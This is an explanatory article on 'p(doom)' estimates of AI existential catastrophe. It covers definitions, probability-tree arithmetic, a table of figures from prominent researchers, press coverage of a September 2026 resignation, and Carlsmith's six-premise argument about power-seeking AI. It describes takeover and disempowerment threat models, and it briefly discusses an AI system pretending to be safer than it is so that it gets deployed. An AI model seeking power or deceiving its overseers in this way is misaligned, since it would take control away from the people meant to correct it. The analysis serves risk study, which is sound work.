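# P(doom) estimates by prominent AI risk advocates, and the objection that they leave out other outcomes

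## What a p(doom) figure says

P(doom) is the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who build AI, study it or campaign about its dangers often give a figure when asked how worried they are. Prominent people have given figures from below 1% to above 99%. Critics of the higher figures object that they rest on a few paths to disaster and give too little weight to other outcomes. Judging that objection requires knowing what each figure means, because two people who both answer "20%" may mean different things.

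Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls p(doom) "a best guess" and adds that no scientific way exists to determine the odds. The technical word for such a guess is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with a frequency measured by John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 he worked out from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but nobody has records of a hundred civilisations that built advanced AI. A person who says 20% is about as confident of doom as of drawing the one black ball from an urn of five. The word "doom" does not imply that the outcome is fixed in advance. The web explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that the figure expresses how likely a catastrophe is to happen,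 not how likely it is to be inevitable.

Credences still follow the rules of probability. If exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, a consistent person's credences in those outcomes add up to 100%. Much of the later argument depends on this rule.

### Origin of the term

The programmer Tim Tyler used the term "p(doom)" in May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. By "doom" he meant the end of the world from any cause, and he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated its probability. He suggested that the reason might be that frightening numbers attract attention, and gave the example of the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the probability at one half in his book *Our Final Century*. In 2010 Tyler used the abbreviation again to criticise the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,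 or MIRI), a non-profit that warned of dangers from AI and raised money to avert them. He thought an organisation with that interest was a poor source for an estimate.

The term then seems to have dropped out of written use for about a decade. A LessWrong user who later searched for it found nothing between Tyler's comments and late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a series of conversations that MIRI published. It is unclear whether Shah coined it independently or picked it up from colleagues.

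OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and that year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn the public about AI. P(doom) had been what Cosmos Institute calls an inside joke, but it became a stock interview question. Many more people learned of it in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation in a widely read post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. The article gave odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher for "the possibility of AI catastrophe", a phrase that doesn't specify what would happen or by when.

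### The four parts of a figure

A p(doom) figure has a definite meaning only once the speaker has settled which event it covers, over what period and under what condition, and whether it is the speaker's own conclusion or one adjusted for what other people think.

The "doom" in a p(doom) figure can refer to different events. Extinction, the narrowest in common use, means that no human being is left alive. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people may or may not survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future for good, though people may go on living in material comfort. They stress that these endpoints can overlap but are not equivalent,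 and an argument that AI could cause severe disruption falls well short of showing that it could kill everyone.

Even scholarly definitions of existential risk differ. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord and counts human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. It also quotes Nick Bostrom's older, wider definition, which concerns the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under that definition, the death of all humans might not count if intelligent machines with a good future survived, but a contented humanity that could never expand beyond the solar system might count. The everyday word "catastrophe" is looser still. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and allows for eventual recovery, whereas humanity never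 regains its full potential after an existential one.

A reader's comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay against the use of the term, uses an invented dialogue to show how two people can misunderstand each other's figures. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob asks why AI systems would kill everyone, then says his own figure is 5% and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Bob also thinks disempowerment is very likely but accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice leaves believing that he puts it at 5%. They think they disagree about how likely disempowerment is, and they never discuss their actual disagreement, which is whether it is acceptable. King also writes that many people stretch the term to cover dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war and climate change.

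The period matters because lengthening it can only raise the probability of a given event or leave it unchanged. If the risk were 1% a year, for example, the chance of the event would be a little under 10% over ten years and about 63% over a hundred. King has seen p(doom) used to mean death from AI within 5 to 10 years and death from AI within 80 to 200 years, and he reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time in the indefinite future. The If Anyone Builds It page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects statements by well-known researchers. On it, one interviewer asks about death from AI before 2100, another speaker gives a figure for "an undefined time period", and a third counts ten years from whenever someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

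A condition is something the speaker assumes before estimating. Many figures assume that somebody builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, or the less demanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human ability across the board. The result is a conditional probability. In symbols, P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and one finds it by dividing the probability that both happen by the probability of B:

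P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *stop talking about p doom* proposes replacing p(doom) with two figures, p(AGI) and p(doom | AGI), the probability of doom if AGI is developed. On If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they would rather see several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. The probability of catastrophe if nobody tries to prevent it differs from a probability that already accounts for such attempts.

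Finally, p(doom) estimates differ in whether they adjust for other people's opinions. Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) defines an independent impression as what a person would believe about a question without that adjustment. The person may use other people's known reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold the view. An all-things-considered estimate also takes that fact into account. Aird, for example, finds it plausible that a dystopia without escape is more likely than extinction, but few people who have thought hard about such risks agree, so he acts on a belief closer to theirs. Gregory Lewis's terms for the two, recorded in the forum's encyclopaedia entry *independent impression*, are "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Hinton has given a figure of each kind, and the higher is more than twice the lower.

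Mixing the two kinds distorts pooled opinions. *EA Concepts*, another post on the forum, gives an example about rain. Aaron's impression is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and he tells Max. Max had thought 80%, so he averages the two and gets 70%. When Aaron asks for Max's view, Max reports the 70%, and Aaron averages again and gets 65%. Had Max reported his original 80%, both would have ended at 70%. Aaron's final number gives his own first opinion three times the weight of Max's, because Max's 70% already included Aaron's 60%. The same can happen when a newspaper or a survey averages p(doom) figures from people who have all heard one another's.

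### The branching tree

Conditional probabilities can be arranged in a tree. It starts from the present and splits at each uncertain event, and every complete route from the root to a tip is a branch, one of the mutually exclusive ways the future could go. To find the probability of a branch, multiply the probabilities along the route, each of them conditional on the splits before it. The overall probability of doom then follows from a sum over all the branches:

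P(doom) = Σ P(branch) × P(doom | branch)

Each product is the probability that that branch happens and ends in doom. No two branches can both happen, so adding the products doesn't count any outcome twice.

The numbers in this small probability tree are invented. Suppose Ana is estimating the risk of existential catastrophe from AI of any kind this century. She gives a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence. If that happens, she gives a 60% chance that the system is aligned, meaning that its goals fit what people want. If it is misaligned, she gives a 25% chance that people contain it by restricting what it can do or shutting it down.

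| Branch | Probability of the branch | Probability of doom within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Superintelligence, aligned | 50% × 60% = 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Superintelligence, misaligned but contained | 50% × 40% × 25% = 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligence, misaligned and not contained | 50% × 40% × 75% = 15% | 80% | 12.0% |
| All branches | 100% | | 15.0% |

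None of the entries for doom is zero or 100%. Even without superintelligence, someone might use a weaker system to design a plague. An obedient superintelligence could serve a permanent tyranny, and containment might fail later. In the worst branch, Ana still gives humanity a 20% chance of keeping its prospects, perhaps because the system has no use for controlling people.

Ana can truthfully give 15% as her p(doom). If asked how likely doom is once someone builds superintelligence, she adds the contributions of the three branches in which that happens, 14%, and divides by their combined probability of 50%, which gives 28%. If asked about a superintelligence whose goals do not fit ours, she divides contributions of 12.5% by a branch probability of 20%, which gives 62.5%. Suppose she also thinks that half of these catastrophes would kill everyone and the other half would leave survivors under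 some lasting loss of control. Her probability of extinction this century is then 7.5%. She can therefore tell one interviewer 7.5% and the next 62.5% without changing her mind, and a reader who sees both figures labeled "p(doom)" will think she has become eight times as worried.

The tree also shows where people disagree. Ben shares all of Ana's numbers except that he puts the chance of superintelligence at 90%. His p(doom) is about 25%, higher than Ana's only because he thinks superintelligence is more likely. Carla gives superintelligence only a 14% chance this century, but she puts the chance of doom at 95% if it comes and, like Ana, at 2% if it does not. Her total is 15%, the same as Ana's, although she thinks superintelligence would be far more dangerous. King lists three questions on which people who compare p(doom) figures may differ without noticing: whether large language models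 can reach AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and whether aligning a superintelligence is hard.

The arithmetic doesn't supply the input probabilities. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) split p(doom) into four component probabilities for a model of economic growth. They call assigning values to these "daunting" and offer only rough guesses loosely tied to what experts have said. A tree shows each guess separately, so a critic can dispute the 80% in Ana's last row without disputing the others.

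The summing rule also requires the branches to cover every way the future could go. Ana's four branches do, because each split is a yes-or-no question. Branches based on detailed stories, such as a war between AI-armed states or a slow drift into dependence on machines, might not cover everything, so the author needs a catch-all branch for outcomes nobody has described. The author also needs to estimate the probability of that branch and the probability of doom within it. An author who omits the branch can still calculate a total, but is then treating the described futures as the only possible ones.

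## The figures prominent people have given

Most readers meet p(doom) figures in lists, which often omit the event, period and condition each figure refers to. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, ranks people among familiar dangers such as Russian roulette and shark attacks. PauseAI admits that the people on the list use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Several of the familiar dangers do have one, such as a year of weekly BASE jumping or the yearly risk of a shark attack. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on extinction risk, includes a similar warning against direct comparison.

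AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* is more careful and records what each person was estimating. For example, it reports that in 2019 Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. A shorter list with only one number per person could include any of these estimates but would leave out the other two.

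The table below uses the original statements where possible. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes six of the people word for word, and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* does the same for Evan Hubinger. The figures for Roman Yampolskiy come from two press reports, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* and an article in Windows Central. "Not stated" means that the point is unclear from the quoted words. The entries are in alphabetical order because ranking them by size would compare probabilities of different events.

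| Person | Figure | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Interview with Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | About 20% | 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 20%, 22% and 46% | 2023 | Most humans die; AI takeover; irreversibly damaged future | Ten years, with almost all of the takeover risk in that time | The ten years begin when AI makes human labour obsolete | His own post; If Anyone Builds It |
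| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | 2023 | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | If Anyone Builds It |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | Over 50%, or 10–20% | 2024 | Existential threat; press reports of the lower figure say extinction | Not stated for the higher figure; 30 years in some reports of the lower | The lower figure allows for other people's opinions | If Anyone Builds It; Axios |
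| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Hindustan Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | 2026 | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Somebody builds superintelligence | Attributed to a post on X |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster, formerly of OpenAI | 70% | 2023 | "AI doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | If Anyone Builds It |
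| Jan Leike, alignment researcher at Anthropic | 10–90% | 2023 | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | If Anyone Builds It |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | None | His book, in AI Impacts |
| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | 77% | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI that plans and acts strategically | By 2070 | None | His written comments, in AI Impacts |
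| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or 99.999999% | 2024 | End of humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Windows Central; TechRadar |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | Over 95%, or close to 100% | Undated; 2022 | AGI kills everyone | Not stated | Somebody builds it | Attributed; AI Impacts |

Similar figures in this table can describe very different levels of risk. Ord's 10% is for any existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years, while Hubinger's "over 10%" is only for the death of every human being within ten years. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about one percentage point per decade, so Hubinger's figure would be about ten times as high, for a narrower event.

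Conditions have a similar effect. Irving's 50% assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so someone who agreed with him but thought superintelligence had only a 40% chance of being built would put the overall risk from it at 20%. Ord has also given a conditional figure, which AI Impacts records as a 20% chance that humanity does not survive with control of its future if something more intelligent than people appears this century. That is consistent with his unconditional figure if he gives such a system roughly an even chance of appearing.

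### Attributed and conflicting figures

Lists commonly give Yudkowsky's p(doom) as over 95%, without a date, and that number should be treated as an attribution. AI Impacts lists "~1", or near certainty, for AGI "killing literally everyone". It cites his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, but the number is AI Impacts' reading of the essay. Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. On the site for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject that figure and call five nines "an insane degree of confidence", but they don't give another. Yudkowsky clearly thinks catastrophe is very likely if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and his reasons matter more to the later argument than whether his number is 95% or 99%.

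Press reports treat Yampolskiy's two figures, 99.9% and 99.999999%, as versions of one opinion. The first gives humanity one chance in a thousand of surviving, and the second gives it one in a hundred million, which is a hundred thousand times smaller. Somebody would need extraordinary evidence to move from the first to the second. Neither headline figure comes with a date by which humanity would end.

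Leike's range is barely an estimate. An interviewer said he had not spent much time on his own p(doom) and guessed that it was between 10% and 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. Listing "10–90%" beside his name gives the impression that he had worked out the two limits.

The lists give conflicting figures for Kokotajlo. One gives 70–80%, from a 2025 interview. An online post advertising a search tool for podcast transcripts gave around 20% for both him and the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked with him on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 2023 statement that doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". The post also described 20% as the lowest figure on the *AI 2027* team, which suggests that its author attributed Alexander's estimate to both men.

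### Christiano's three figures

Christiano led work on language-model alignment at OpenAI and helped invent a widely used method for training AI systems on human feedback. On the podcast Bankless in April 2023, he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also said that, overall, the chance of doom might be closer to "50-50" shortly after AI systems reach human level (both quoted in Fortune, 2023).

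Journalists chose between these answers. Cuthbertson (2023) used the second in the headline *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, and Al-Sibai used the top of the first range in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Both numbers were real, but a reader who saw only the headlines would think that two people had made forecasts or that one person had changed his mind.

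Christiano noticed that people were misreading his podcast answers, and on 27 April, six days before the "50%" headline appeared, he published a post with separate estimates for different outcomes. He gave a 22% probability of AI takeover, 20% that more than half of humans die within ten years of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete), and 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same ten years.

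The three figures overlap, so adding them would count some futures twice. The table below separates them. The 24%, 26% and 11% in its second column follow from Christiano's other numbers by addition or subtraction.

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but an irreversibly damaged future | 9% | 15% | 24% |
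| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Within the 22% for takeover, 15 points come from systems that people build and 7 from smarter systems that those systems build later. The 9% covers mass death without a takeover during the rapid change that powerful AI brings, for instance in a more destructive war. The 15% covers other ways of ruining the future. Christiano's examples are a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and people driving themselves crazy.

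If doom means existential catastrophe, his figure was 46%, and the "50%" headline was close. If it means that everyone dies within ten years of powerful AI arriving, his figure was at most 20%, because 20% was his estimate that most people would die, and some might survive. In more than half of the futures he counted as irreversibly damaged, most people are still alive after those ten years, which a newspaper reader would not guess from the word "doom".

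The estimates also assume that people make a realistic effort to prevent a takeover. In a discussion below the post, Christiano said that with no such effort, he would raise his figure for human-built systems from 15% to about 50%. He wrote that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Only the 15% had much connection with his daily work, and he advised against deferring even to that.

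### Hinton's two figures

In June 2024 Hinton answered questions at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He said his independent impression was that the existential risk was more than 50%, but his estimate was 10–20% once he allowed for other people's opinions.

The gap between Hinton's own estimate of 50% and the 10% to 20% he gives after considering other people's views shows how far he defers to them. If he took a weighted average of his view and theirs, and everybody else put the risk at zero, his own view would have 40% of the weight in a result of 20%, and 20% of the weight in a result of 10%. If the others put the risk above zero, his view would have less weight. Hinton has not described such a calculation, and people rarely adjust their beliefs by formula, but any reasonable version of it would give more weight to his colleagues than to himself.

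News reports usually give Hinton's lower figure. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports it as a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades, and does not mention the higher one. Yudkowsky and Soares's page of expert opinions quotes only the higher one. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. Readers need the higher figure to see where Hinton's own reasoning leads, or to average his opinion with those of other experts, since the lower figure already includes some of theirs. The lower figure would be the better guide for a decision that Hinton himself had to make.

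PauseAI gives a third version, an undated remark that good outcomes for humanity are "Kinda 50-50." An outcome can fail to be good without being an existential catastrophe, so this is not the same as a 50% p(doom).

### The warning of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", but he gave no probability.

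Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that a few minutes later Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the estimate was his own and that Anthropic had not adopted it.

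In a follow-up, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems build better AI systems. Most of his 10% must therefore come from scenarios where superintelligence arrives within ten years. He doesn't give the probability of that arrival in his posts, or of extinction once it happens. If he gave the arrival a 50% chance, his probability of extinction after it would be around 20% or more.

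Other researchers supported the warning. Samuel Marks, who works on the supervision of AI systems at Anthropic, said developers think extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Coxon himself told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

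Some reports soon merged the two men's statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's date. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly, but the summary above the article attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". Ten years from Hubinger's post runs to September 2036, whereas this decade ends little more than four years after the post. A 10% risk spread evenly over the ten years would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

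Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg count that Constantin repeats. Many readers suspected a marketing stunt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Axios put as high as $2 trillion, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Richard Seymour argued this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adding that fantasies of extinction distract from the harm AI already does. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was "shocked" by the posts but told the BBC that some of the messaging could be public relations.

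Coxon's case fits this explanation poorly. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that such warnings hurt the companies, because politicians use them to call for pauses and hearings, though speaking out can also start a career. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing. However, neither sincerity nor a financial interest determines whether someone's estimate is accurate.

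Other critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI or has a record of predicting one. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asked where such probabilities come from and doubted that AI researchers know much about the fields an extinction would have to involve, such as biology. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but found the account of the companies' thinking disturbing and plausible.

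Axios attributed part of the alarm to a difference in how people use percentages. People inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for being very uncertain about an unprecedented technology. The public compares it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane, and no airline could operate if one in ten of its flights crashed. Hubinger's words support the public's reading better, since he named the event and the period and did not say that he was only expressing uncertainty.

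### Which figures are still current

Several of the figures that circulated that month were years old. Bengio's 20% dates from July 2023 and still appears in lists. Axios repeated Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25% in September 2026, but it presented both as earlier statements, so this isn't evidence that either man had reconsidered his figure and kept it. One widely used list gives Amodei's figure as 10–25%, but dates it to the interview in which he said 25%. Estimates can also change quickly. In 2023, Hendrycks said his was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

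Soares and Christiano both spoke again in September 2026, and neither gave a percentage. Soares said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he meant literally everyone on the planet dying and that he thought this "the most likely outcome". That phrase may mean a probability above one half, or only that no other single outcome is as likely. Either way, everyone dying is a narrower event than the one he put at 77% in 2021, which was any existential catastrophe from strategic AI by 2070.

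Christiano joined OpenAI's board on 9 September. He wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people build it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. "Expect" suggests a probability above one half. This can be consistent with the 22% he gave for takeover in 2023, because that figure allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover, while the new statement assumes that alignment has not improved enough.

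## Estimates made by multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Most of the figures in the table of prominent people came from interviews or short posts, without a calculation. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, published a calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split one kind of catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of it happening by 2070. A year later he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%.

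A step-by-step estimate like this one follows a single branch of a probability tree, so each number has to be the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The fifth number in Carlsmith's chain, for example, is the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity in a world where they have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world while estimating that chance will probably set it too low.

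### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people.

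| Premise | In plain words | Probability, given the premises above | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
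| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65% for timelines from other forecasts and invited readers to substitute their own estimates. He gave an 80% chance that there would be incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities would help with many jobs. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that people would use collections of narrow, specialised systems for those jobs instead.

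Carlsmith found alignment difficulty the hardest premise to think about. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) simplifies it to the claim that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones. Carlsmith's version also requires the dangerous system to be much easier to build than a safe one, yet still attractive to use. A system could make itself attractive by pretending to be safer than it is, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour and expected ordinary testing to reveal many other faults. However, a company might overestimate its control over a very profitable system, or use it despite the danger because competitors were doing so.

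Once people are building systems that are both dangerous and tempting, he put the chance of serious damage at 65%. He did not put it higher partly because he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people time to react. He put disempowerment at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human power. He admitted that he had not thought much about the final 95%.

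### What happens to the other outcomes

The other 95% of the probability covers futures in which at least one premise fails, and Carlsmith's numbers determine how likely each premise is to be the first to fail. There is a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, a 13% chance that people can but lack strong incentives to, and about a 31% chance that the alignment premise fails, for instance because safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build. Another 7% covers futures where dangerous systems do less than a trillion dollars of damage, and 8% covers futures where they do more damage but humanity keeps or recovers its power. In the remaining 0.3% or so, humanity loses power permanently but this turns out not to be an existential catastrophe.

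The calculation therefore includes these outcomes without describing them. It doesn't explain how alignment came to be manageable in the 31%, and some of the outcomes are bad. The 8% consists of worlds in which AI has cost more than the Chernobyl disaster, and the 35% includes any world where APS systems arrive in 2071 and destroy humanity soon after. A different method lists the ways in which humanity could survive.

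In the tree from the first section, Ana gave every branch some chance of doom, but Carlsmith's product leaves out any doom that might follow an exit. He left it out deliberately because he was estimating only the risk from AI systems that seek power against human wishes. That excludes a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule forever and a misaligned system that ruins the future without seeking power. If the exits carried an average 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by such routes (an invented figure), they would add 4.7 percentage points and nearly double the total.

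Carlsmith's six premises do not cover some catastrophes of the kind he meant to include. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when no strong incentive exists. He therefore called his product a lower bound and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he explained why he did not add more. The last three premises hold in almost any catastrophe of this type, so only the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty are likely to be false when one happens. He did not think such cases made up more than about half of the risk.

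He also had a doubt in the opposite direction. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, though only roughly.

### The rise to over 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He did not publish new values for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he revised. Expecting advanced AI sooner could not explain the increase by itself. If he had become certain that people could build APS systems by 2070 and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 7.9%.

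In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that, in general, a person who thinks AGI is likely but not certain to arrive, and sees a small risk if it does, can expect to become more worried as it approaches, but only up to a point. In his own case, he must have either raised his probability for another premise or given more weight to catastrophes outside the six premises.

The best clue is in Carlsmith's replies to a review by Nate Soares, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise, because a world where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be closer to a world where it takes over than he had assumed. If he changed only that premise, he would have to raise it from 40% to about 78% to bring the product to 10%. Smaller changes to several premises would also be enough. For example,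 raising timelines to 80%, alignment difficulty to 50% and disempowerment to 55% gives 10.9%.

### Shorter calculations by Ord and Bengio

Toby Ord gets his estimate of one in ten by multiplying a roughly 50% chance that AI will surpass people by a 20% risk if it does. The 50% comes from *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, where he took the overall view of AI experts to be that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. The 20% covers everything in Carlsmith's last five premises, which multiply to 7.9%. Ord's total is about twice Carlsmith's, mainly because he thinks advanced AI is more dangerous once it exists, but also because he counts catastrophes up to 2120.

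Yoshua Bengio explained his 20% estimate to the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level ability within a decade. He thought it more than 50% likely that AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity on a large scale, and he gave humanity perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. Three factors of 50% multiply to 12.5%, so the second would have to be 80% for the product to be 20%. He described these as some of the inputs to his figure and may not have multiplied them exactly. His second factor includes deliberate misuse by people, which Carlsmith left out.

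A reader can quickly check the arithmetic of an estimate with only two or three factors, but has fewer separate steps to dispute. Someone who doubts Ord's 20% cannot tell whether they disagree with him about how hard alignment is or about what people would do after an accident.

### Where Soares and the superforecasters differ

Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number much too low. He first used a three-premise version of the argument from the appendix of Carlsmith's report. The premises are that people can build APS systems by 2070, that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones and still attractive to use, and that those systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and said that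 even this was probably low, partly because some catastrophes would not satisfy all three premises.

He then quickly assigned probabilities to the six premises and got 69%. He said the figure dropped because long chains of premises tend to understate risk, a criticism that also applies to Carlsmith's 5%.

A third set of values comes from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review the report. Carlsmith published their numbers beside his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

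| Premise | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares, 2021 | Soares's value divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Product | 0.2% | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 |

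Most of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If Carlsmith used Soares's values for those two and kept his own for the other four, his result would rise from 5% to 27%. If he instead used Soares's values for the other four, it would rise to 13%.

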